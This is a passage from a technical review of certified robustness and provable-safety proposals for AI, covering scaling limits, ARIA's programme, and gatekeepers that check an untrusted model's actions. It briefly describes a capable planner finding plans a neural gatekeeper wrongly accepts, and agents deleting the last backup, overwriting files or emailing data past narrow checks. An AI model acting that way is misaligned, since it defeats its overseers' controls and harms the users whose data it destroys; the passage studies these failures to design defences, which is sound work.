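Synthetic data has not matched that rate of 5 points per doubling. Four million generated images, 80 times as many as CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (more than six doublings), raised BRONet's certified accuracy by only 7.7 points, from 70.6% to 78.3%. Gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, and an image generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs may add little new information.

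How much computation it would take to finish the job is known only roughly, and only for robustness against attacks rather than certified robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They then fitted the loss under attack to a formula in the number of parameters N and training images D:

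$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data, and both B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. Their best network used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ operations, and was 74% accurate under attack. The fitted curve levels off near 90%, and reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. In a small test, human accuracy also seemed to level off near 90%, because the attack had changed what some of the images showed.

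This estimate extends a curve by nine orders of magnitude and assumes the methods of 2024. Better methods could lower it. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, beat the previous best result with 20% less training computation. The ceiling on accuracy is harder to raise, because certified accuracy for a given network and ball can never exceed accuracy under attack. If 10% of the attacked images no longer match their labels, no proof technique can raise certified accuracy above 90%.

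### Probabilistic certificates

Randomized smoothing still achieves higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 45.0% at radius 1 and 28.0% at radius 2 for an older smoothed classifier trained on adversarial images. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 1 is half as high as that classifier's. Smoothing methods that use a diffusion model to remove noise from the noisy copies of an image before classifying them do better still.

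These figures are less precise, because smoothing needs so many runs of the network that papers usually test only about 500 ImageNet images. Each certificate also has a small chance of being false. If all the noisy copies of an image get the same answer, cutting that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius, because the lower limit on the winning class's probability is α^(1/n) for n copies and an accepted error rate of α. Hu, Zou and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that the number of runs grows exponentially as the chance of a false certificate falls. The large number of runs needed in the first place is a stronger objection.

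### Certificates for ℓ∞ balls

Bound propagation, the main approach to ℓ∞ certificates, has not scaled to networks nearly as large as LipNeXt. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), like other recent work, still uses a seven-layer convolutional network. Its ℓ∞ radii are 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, which has 64 by 64 images. These threat models are demanding. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.65 brightness levels, and the smaller CIFAR-10 radius above is two levels, about three times as large.

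Networks trained on attacked images resist attacks well, but verifiers cannot certify them in a reasonable time. Verifiers can certify networks trained on interval bounds, but this training considerably reduces ordinary accuracy. The best current methods combine the two objectives. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a teacher, a network of the same design trained only against attacks, and trains the certifiable network to produce features similar to the teacher's. The resulting network had much better certified robustness than its teacher and a better balance of accuracy and robustness than earlier certified networks. De Palma still describes the gap between certified and empirical robustness as "ever-present".

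The yearly competition for verifiers shows what they can do on existing networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* ranks thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN first. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change. Another uses two vision transformers, with two and three layers, that divide a CIFAR-10 image into 4 and 16 patches, compared with 576 in LLaVA's encoder. Their proposers made them this small because transformers are hard to verify. The transformers classify 59.8% and 62.2% of unaltered images correctly, and tools have 100 seconds per image to prove robustness to a change of one brightness level per value.

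### How small the certified radius is

LiResNet takes ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, and LipNeXt follows its overall layout. An image of that size has 150,528 values. If an ℓ2 change of 36/255, the usual certified radius, is spread evenly over all of them, each value changes by 0.09 brightness levels, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. If values can change only by whole levels, this radius allows a one-level change in at most 1,296 values, under 1% of the image, or a 36-level change in a single value. A radius of 1 allows a one-level change in 43% of the values. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change about 135 times the usual certified radius.

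Even so, certifying such a small ball rules out real failures. Brau and colleagues plot an example in which an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's lead for the correct class falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, half the usual radius.

There is some reason for optimism about scale. Deterministic certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from nothing to 35.0% in 2023 and 41.2% in 2026. Accuracy keeps improving as networks get wider, and the largest network has not yet been trained on synthetic ImageNet images. But that network misclassifies 43% of unaltered photographs, compared with about 23% for the original CLIP. The network also cannot certify a correct answer for most photographs, even against changes too small to see.

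Further gains at a radius of 36/255 therefore seem likely, but the same trend doesn't imply useful certificates at much larger radii. Increasing the radius about sevenfold, from 36/255 to 1, cuts LipNeXt's certified accuracy almost in half. Tests of attacks commonly allow every color value in an image to change by up to 8 brightness levels. Covering all such changes would take an ℓ2 radius about 86 times as large as 36/255.

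## What the scaling record implies for proposals of provably safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of safety for AI systems far more capable than the image classifiers certified so far. Whether the record on classifiers counts against their proposals depends on what each one would prove.

### Two proposals

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that every powerful AI system come with a proof that it meets requirements set by people. The main tool is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof of its own compliance. Hardware would enforce the requirements, so that a graphics processor would run only code with a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would fill only orders that met its formal rules. An untrusted AI could write both the code and the proof, because a faulty proof would fail the check. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard,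 and a complete checker for one formal system takes only about 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AI. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a computer's safety has no proof, there must be some way to make it unsafe, which a powerful adversary may find. But the theorem does not limit the length of the proof. A system could be safe even if its shortest safety proof is too long for any computer to store, so the lack of a known proof is weak evidence of a flaw.

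Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because the advantage of networks is in learning algorithms rather than running them. The rewriting is the most speculative step in the plan, since whatever a language model uses to summarise a legal dispute may have no short, exact description like that of a sorting algorithm. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to turn its own knowledge into code may have to be as capable as the systems they want to control.

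*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader framework with three parts. A safety specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. A verifier proves that the predicted effects meet the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they do not. Norm-ball certificates have no world model, so they can only relate a network's inputs to its outputs.

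The world model may be wrong, and the framework can allow for this. Suppose that it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and that the verifier has proved a system safe for n steps relative to the model. Then

$$P(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps in the real world}) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε, the bound on the probability of failure at each step, is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of no failure is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or shut down safely.

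### Where ARIA's programme stands

The main public attempt to build such a system is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led until this year at ARIA, a British government research funder. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for the programme from May 2026, describes how its aims have changed. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

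AI then improved faster than the programme had assumed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled a plan to fund specialised machine learning research because general models would probably soon have many of the required abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million to software for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

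According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of verification. But the emphasis has moved from guaranteeing what a powerful AI does to the more modest goal of using AI to secure the software around it.

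### A pessimistic argument

The record on image classifiers suggests the following argument against provably safe AI:

1. After about a decade of work on the simplest specification, researchers can offer only partial guarantees for image classifiers.
2. Specifications that rule out catastrophes are harder.
3. Frontier models are much larger than any certified classifier, and developers keep changing them.
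4. Proofs about the weights of frontier models will therefore not arrive in time.

The first premise is accurate, but a specification that is simple to write can be hard to satisfy. An input counts towards certified accuracy only if the classifier gives the right answer throughout the ball around it. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, the proof method worked, and the difficulty was learning a robust rule that generalised. A safety property that does not require the model to be accurate might avoid this difficulty.

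The second premise combines the difficulty of defining a safety property with the difficulty of proving it. A catastrophe is certainly harder to define than a constant label, but proving that a system avoids a given bad output is not always harder than proving that a label stays constant, especially if the system can refuse to act. VALID's bound for every prompt, for instance, relies on the system being able to decline to answer. The controller of a moving car cannot simply refuse to act, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup to take over when the main system fails.

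Model size is a real obstacle. The largest certified classifier has two billion parameters, while the language model Kimi K2 has a trillion and relies on attention, which is hard to bound. Frequent model updates are a smaller obstacle, because if training enforces a bound on every layer, each new version has its own bound and developers don't have to redo the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly expect developers to reuse specifications and verification methods across many systems. But enforcing a useful bound currently makes models much less capable, as Newhouse and colleagues found with language models.

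The conclusion is probably right for models built the way they are today. A general safety proof would need a tighter analysis of attention, a formal definition of harm and a model that actually has the property, and none of these is close. The argument is weaker against future models designed for verification, because the record covers only past methods, and AI may speed up the search for better ones. The argument also doesn't address most of what Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple and their co-authors propose, since they would mainly verify something other than the weights of a large network.

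### What each proposal would verify

| What the proof covers | Example | How much the classifier record counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a large network | No prompt can make a language model give harmful advice | Heavily |
| A small neural controller | A network that steers an aircraft using a few measurements | Moderately, and more as inputs and networks grow |
| Each plan or action | A gatekeeper checks a proposed setting for a power grid | Little, unless the gatekeeper relies on a learned model |
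| Ordinary code | An AI writes a firewall and proves that it blocks forbidden traffic | Hardly at all |
| A hardware lock | A DNA synthesiser runs only orders with an approved digital signature | Hardly at all |

Proofs about small controllers most resemble norm-ball certificates. Ammann plans to use neural certificates, which are learned functions that make a property easier to prove. For example, a function V might assign a number to every state of a system. If V is below 1 at the start, above 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises while the controller is acting, the system can never become unsafe. Training can find a candidate for V, but these conditions must then be proved across whole regions of states. Bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds can do this for small networks, but they loosen as the networks grow, as they do for classifiers.

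Checking individual actions avoids most of this problem. Suppose a large network proposes settings for a power grid, and a monitor uses a model of the grid to predict the result of each one. The monitor accepts a setting only if a simple backup controller could still return the grid to normal afterwards. Otherwise the backup takes over. The proof has to cover the monitor, the backup and the model of the grid, but not the large network, which can be unreliable or even hostile without invalidating the proof.

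The classifier record becomes relevant again if the gatekeeper contains a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues include specifications written in formal logic that use neural networks to recognise human concepts. A rule might be "never move the arm while a person is within reach", with a network determining what counts as a person. A capable planner searching for plans the gatekeeper will accept may, like an attacker searching for adversarial examples, find one that the network wrongly scores as safe. The proof about the rest of the system would not prevent this. Such proposals therefore need robust classifiers, but certification within small norm balls would cover only some of the inputs the planner could produce.

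It is also unclear how much of a frontier model's work could pass through a gatekeeper. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, asked how anyone could model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI will not exploit it. The critic also asked roughly how much economically valuable work would remain if AI were limited to tasks people can formally verify.

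Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. This is sound if the set is large enough, but a large set can make the proof impossible. If the model allows that a listener might do anything after hearing a sentence, then any sentence could be followed by harm, and the gatekeeper will block them all. A smaller set would let useful advice through, but someone would have to justify leaving out the other reactions.

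### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a proof about a physical system is a proof about a simplified model of it, because proofs apply to symbols and rules. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but they did not prove that the spacecraft would land. By one analysis Dickson cites, software and programming faults account for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

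Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would need detailed measurements of the body to start from. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden defects or altered circuits. Ammann lists a version of this problem among the programme's open challenges.

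Omohundro replied that the essay attacks a more ambitious plan than the one proposed. A DNA synthesiser can refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approved authority, so it does not have to predict what the sequence will do to a human body. Engineers can try to prove that this lock works. Omohundro added that simulation is only one way to prove things about physical systems. Conservation of energy, for instance, limits how far an ideal spring can ever stretch, and no one has to calculate the spring's path to prove that limit.

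This is a good answer for locks, login systems and other devices that people design to be simple. It works by moving the hard judgement outside the proof. Experts still have to decide which DNA sequences deserve a signature, and the proof does not make their decision correct. Omohundro's other example, that engineers already build reliable bridges from models and design rules, is less convincing when an adversary is involved. Another commenter pointed out that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably make it do so within the rules, because they are written for designers who want it to stand.

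Dickson also describes supporters of the framework as hoping to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, objected that the 2024 framework allows specifications with a stated probability of harm. The objection is correct, but the probability still comes from a world model. If the model omits a way for a virus to spread, a calculated risk of one in a billion may be far too low. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ helps only if observational evidence justifies the value of ε.

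Proofs about software require modelling much less of the physical world, which makes cybersecurity a sensible place for ARIA to start. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* explains that defenders have to secure every entry point because an attacker needs only one. A proof suits this problem because it covers all inputs within its assumptions. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was the labour of writing proofs, which grew steeply with the size of the system.

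### What cheaper proofs change

AI is now removing much of that labour in mathematics. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture was that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, grows no faster than a polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading a public collaboration that tried to settle the question in 2010.

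The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the result for that reason, without having looked at the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on this kind of trust in a small checker rather than in the AI that wrote the proof. Machine checking used to lag far behind discovery. A mathematician disproved the original, stricter Hirsch conjecture in 2010, and *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*, which describes a machine check of counterexamples to it, appeared in 2023.

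This is strong evidence that AI can find difficult proofs, and it makes verified software look much more practical. It is weaker evidence about verifying neural networks. The Hirsch disproof is 57 pages long (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). An AI can find a proof of that length only if one exists, and there are two reasons one might not exist for a given network.

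One obstacle to proving a model safe is that the property to be proved may be false. For example, the standard version of LLaVA is not robust to tiny changes to a photograph, so no prover, however capable, can prove that it is.

A property may also be true but have no short proof. Because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, short proofs for all robust networks would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. For some networks, the shortest proof may be little better than an enormous list of cases.

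Another recent AI result bears on this limit but does not remove it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve problems such as 3-SAT in the worst case. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that such a disproof would not make P equal to NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

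Making proofs easier to produce could help more with theorems about whole families of networks. For example, a tight bound on a new form of attention might have a proof of ordinary length and apply to every model that used that form of attention. Developers would then need only a short calculation for each set of weights. AI could also search for designs that make such theorems possible.

None of this supplies a specification. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture had a precise statement that experts had agreed on for years, so the AI only had to settle whether it was true. Even so, Huiberts warns that the disproof, though correct, has little practical relevance. The conjecture matters for the simplex method, a standard algorithm for optimisation problems, which in theory moves along the edges of a polytope. That theory describes real software poorly because it leaves out the numerical tricks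 that implementations use. Huiberts and colleagues have proved that one version with such a trick runs in polynomial time.

AI can help people write specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it propose candidates and find cases where two of them conflict. People would still have to choose among the candidates, and Tegmark and Omohundro intend to leave that choice to humans. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will rest more on specifications and assumptions, so mistakes in them will matter more. For example, an AI could already write a program that deletes old backups and prove that the program never deletes a file less than 30 days old. If every newer backup has failed and the specification does not require a working replacement, the program can delete the last good copy and still meet the specification.

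## What a competitive verification-friendly architecture would need

Verifying an arbitrary network is hard, but developers can choose which network to build. For classifiers, *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) proves that a single function can be accurate, robust and easy to certify.

### A perfectly certifiable classifier

For any classifier F, let d(x) be the ℓ2 distance from an input x to F's nearest decision boundary. We can define a second classifier that gives the class F(x) a score of d(x) and every other class a score of 0. It makes the same predictions as F, but the gap between its top two scores equals the distance an attacker would have to move the input to change the prediction.

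To certify with this gap, we need to know how fast it can change. If two inputs x and x′ get the same class, their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between them. If they get different classes, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point a, so

$$d(x) + d(x') \;\le\; \|x - a\| + \|a - x'\| \;=\; \|x - x'\|$$

In both cases, the difference between any two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The certified radius at x is therefore d(x), which is also the true radius. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a boundary can stay at least ε away from all of them, which gives the classifier 100% certified accuracy at radius ε.

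The proof does not give a method for computing d(x). For an existing ReLU network, computing it exactly would solve the NP-complete verification problem. Training has to find a network that approximates d, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be easy or practical.

Part of the difficulty is that most certified networks are piecewise linear, meaning their scores consist of flat pieces. In Leino's two-input example, the classifier picks one class if both inputs are negative and the other otherwise, so its boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. A network with two hidden units can produce this boundary by using the larger input as its score gap. At (3, 4), the gap certifies a radius of 4, but the nearest boundary point, the origin, is 5 away. The certificate is too small because points at a fixed distance from a corner lie on an arc, which flat pieces can only approximate.

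Leino trained networks with 2, 20 and 200 hidden units on data placed around such a corner. The boundary itself needed only 2 units, but only the network with 200 certified nearly all the points. The loss can be greater in higher dimensions. Where 100 flat boundaries meet at right angles, a point can be 10 away from the corner but have a score gap of only 1. Training also encourages rounding off corners only near the training examples, so a new input may be robust without being certifiable. Leino suggests smooth activation functions as a remedy.

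This is encouraging for image classifiers, whose classes seem to be well separated, but less so for language models, because texts with opposite meanings can differ by one character.

### Six requirements

An architecture for frontier models would have to meet several requirements at once. Each needs a measurement that could show a failure.

| Requirement | Measurement that would show it met |
|---|---|
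| Capability | The same loss and task scores as a standard transformer with equal training computation, at several sizes |
| Tight composition | A proven sensitivity that stays within a small factor of the highest sensitivity any attack can find, even as layers are added |
| Mixing of distant tokens | Equal accuracy at finding and combining facts that are far apart in long texts |
| Sound arithmetic | A proof that covers rounding in the deployed number format, and no false certificates when researchers search for them, even in tampered weights |
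| Cheap certificates | Little added time or cost for each generated token |
| A property worth proving | A specification that excludes most known serious failures and still allows most useful outputs |

Composing layer bounds tightly is hard because their errors multiply. If the sensitivity bound for each of 100 layers is 10% too high, the overall bound is about 13,800 times too high. If each is 1% too high, the overall bound is 2.7 times too high.

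The limit on computation rules out most existing verifiers. Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods for verifying already trained networks can take up to five minutes per image on a small network. At that rate, certifying every token of a 1,000-token answer would take three and a half days. Randomized smoothing with 100 noisy copies would multiply the computation for each token by 100. A Lipschitz certificate takes almost no computation by comparison.

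The last requirement is partly independent of the architecture. Suppose a language model met the first five, and its certificates proved that tiny changes to the token vectors never alter the next token. Most of those changes don't correspond to any text, so the proofs would be nearly useless, even though they would be sound and take little compute.

### Networks with bounded layers

Neither of the two designs that bound every layer directly combines attention, a tight bound and competitive accuracy. The norm-constrained transformers of Newhouse and colleagues keep a form of attention, but their bound reached 10²⁶⁴ when they matched an ordinary model's accuracy. LipNeXt, a shift-based image classifier, uses orthogonal matrices to keep its bounds tight, but it has no attention and misclassifies 43% of ImageNet photographs.

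LipNeXt's shifts would seriously limit it on text. If each block shifts information by one position, 32 blocks can carry it only 32 tokens. Doubling the shift from one block to the next would cover 1,023 positions in ten blocks, but information would still follow fixed paths, unlike in attention, where the paths depend on the text. Hu and colleagues leave training LipNeXt on pairs of images and text to future work, so its value for language is unknown.

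### Networks built for analysis

Other researchers want networks whose computations people can read from the weights. They mainly want to understand the networks, but that understanding could also help with proofs.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a replacement for the ordinary MLP. A bilinear MLP has no ReLU or similar function. It computes two linear functions of its input, Wx and Vx, and multiplies them component by component. Any chosen output is then a quadratic function of the input, which linear algebra splits into separate terms:

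$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each vector vᵢ is a pattern the layer detects, and λᵢ is that pattern's weight. In three language models, the two most important patterns alone approximated most of the features examined, with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active.

Bilinear layers come closest to meeting the capability requirement. They reached the same loss as ordinary layers with equal training time, and a marginally worse loss with equal data. Pearce and colleagues also think bounds on a layer's output are plausible. For example, if every ignored λᵢ is at most 0.05 in size, the ignored terms can change the output by at most 0.05‖x‖².

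Composing such bounds across layers is harder. The slope of a quadratic grows with its input, so a bilinear layer, like an attention layer, has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded. Polynomial degrees also multiply when layers are composed. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers whose attention is also bilinear, and reports that they perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks. That attention layer is a polynomial of degree 5, so a block that combines it with a bilinear MLP has degree 10, and 12 blocks have degree 10¹². Having an exact formula for the whole network therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can bound it.

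Sparse networks simplify the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could perform a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit for choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark has nine connections.

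Reading a circuit can reveal how it will fail. One model estimated a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar capability. A readable mechanism can still be wrong, and because this one fails on some long lists, no proof could show that the model always closes brackets correctly, however simple its circuit.

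Sparse models fail the capability requirement. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will probably never reach the frontier. They tested their circuits by replacing everything outside them with average values, which shows how the circuits behave on typical inputs but not on every input.

### Compact proofs

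In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of how models work internally to prove facts about the models' performance. They trained tiny transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by trying them all.

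Shorter proofs relied on how the models worked. Each model attended more to larger numbers and copied what it attended to, and the order of the numbers barely mattered. The researchers could therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers and use the results to bound all the others. An even shorter proof used more of this explanation and checked even fewer cases.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
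|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on the fuller explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Unlike a norm-ball certificate, these proofs cover every possible input and establish how often the answer is right. But they only establish an average, so a model with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could fail on any particular input.

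The main obstacle to verifying larger models is the part of the network that nobody can explain. This part may have little effect in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst possible combination of its effects, and these worst-case assumptions compound from one component to the next.

People also had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to generate one automatically, at least in principle, from a crosscoder, which is a network trained to describe all of a model's layers with a single list of features. If eₗ is the largest error in the description at layer l, then

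$$e_l \;\le\; K_l\, e_{l-1} + t_l$$

where Kₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and tₗ is the new error that the layer adds. For a language model with 33 million parameters, this gave informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

The formula suggests that bounded layers and interpretability could help each other. If every K were 1, errors would add up instead of multiplying. A design that combined the two would still need descriptions accurate enough to keep each tₗ small.

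Those descriptions are fragile at present. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) certifies how closely similar descriptions match GPT-2 when an attacker can replace words with synonyms. Training the descriptions with verification in mind cut the certified error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could certify only two or three of the 20 most active features as staying active. They attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym. Their verifier could not handle the whole model, so they checked each layer separately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies narrower statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most weight across a bounded set of inputs.

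### Proving a small part and leaving the rest

A developer can avoid most of the list by leaving the large model unverified and checking its outputs with a small gate, like the monitor for a power grid. If S is a set of permitted outputs, and someone proves that the gate accepts nothing outside S, then for every prompt x

$$\text{system}(x) \in S \cup \{\text{refusal}\}$$

The proof assumes nothing about the model, which can use ordinary attention, run in any number format and change every week.

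The agent told to "Delete the old backups" could be put behind a gate that allows it to delete a file only after checking that another copy restores correctly. The gate can be ordinary code, and a proof about it covers every deletion, whatever the prompt or the model's goal. It would prevent the agent from deleting the last working copy after last night's backup failed, because the gate checks for that failure, which the model has no information about.

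The gate can stop only the kinds of action it checks. If it checks only deletions, the agent can still overwrite the file with zeros or email its contents to a stranger. The developer can extend the gate to cover both, but it then has to distinguish legitimate edits from destructive ones and proper recipients from improper ones. At some point rules can't make these distinctions, and the gate needs a neural network to judge content.

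That network must recognise harm in anything the large model can write, so it needs to be capable too. A small filter may miss a threat in an obscure language or a simple code, and a robustness certificate would not correct that mistake. Mangal and colleagues also note that models usually run inside larger systems, and that researchers have hardly explored whether making a model robust makes the whole system safe.

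Gates are the most practical option for actions whose conditions ordinary code can check, such as deleting files, transferring money or operating a machine within fixed limits. They offer much less protection when the danger lies in the meaning of a text.

### Who would pay for it

Mangal and colleagues observe that companies deploy models known to be vulnerable, and that few use certified defences. A maker of aircraft or medical devices might accept a less capable network in return for a proof of robustness, because the network has one job and a failure could kill someone. A company selling a general assistant has less reason to give up capability, particularly if its competitors do not. It might do so if a law required it, but a law could hardly require an architecture that nobody has built.

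Training stability already gives developers a reason besides verification to limit weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2. Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation, may be another. The largest activation was 148,480 in Newhouse and colleagues' ordinary model and 160 in their constrained model, which was equally accurate. If 256 evenly spaced levels had to cover all the positive and negative activations, the levels would be about 1,160 apart in the ordinary model and 1.25 apart in the constrained one. Real systems reduce this difference by using separate scales for different parts of the network and unevenly spaced levels. Newhouse and colleagues present low-precision computation only as an opportunity. Smaller activations would also reduce the rounding errors that can make certificates false.

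These incentives could make bounded weights common, but they do not require tight bounds. That constrained model still has an astronomically large bound. A developer who wants only stable training and more efficient arithmetic has no need to lower it, and lowering it far enough for a useful certificate has so far reduced capability more than any other step.
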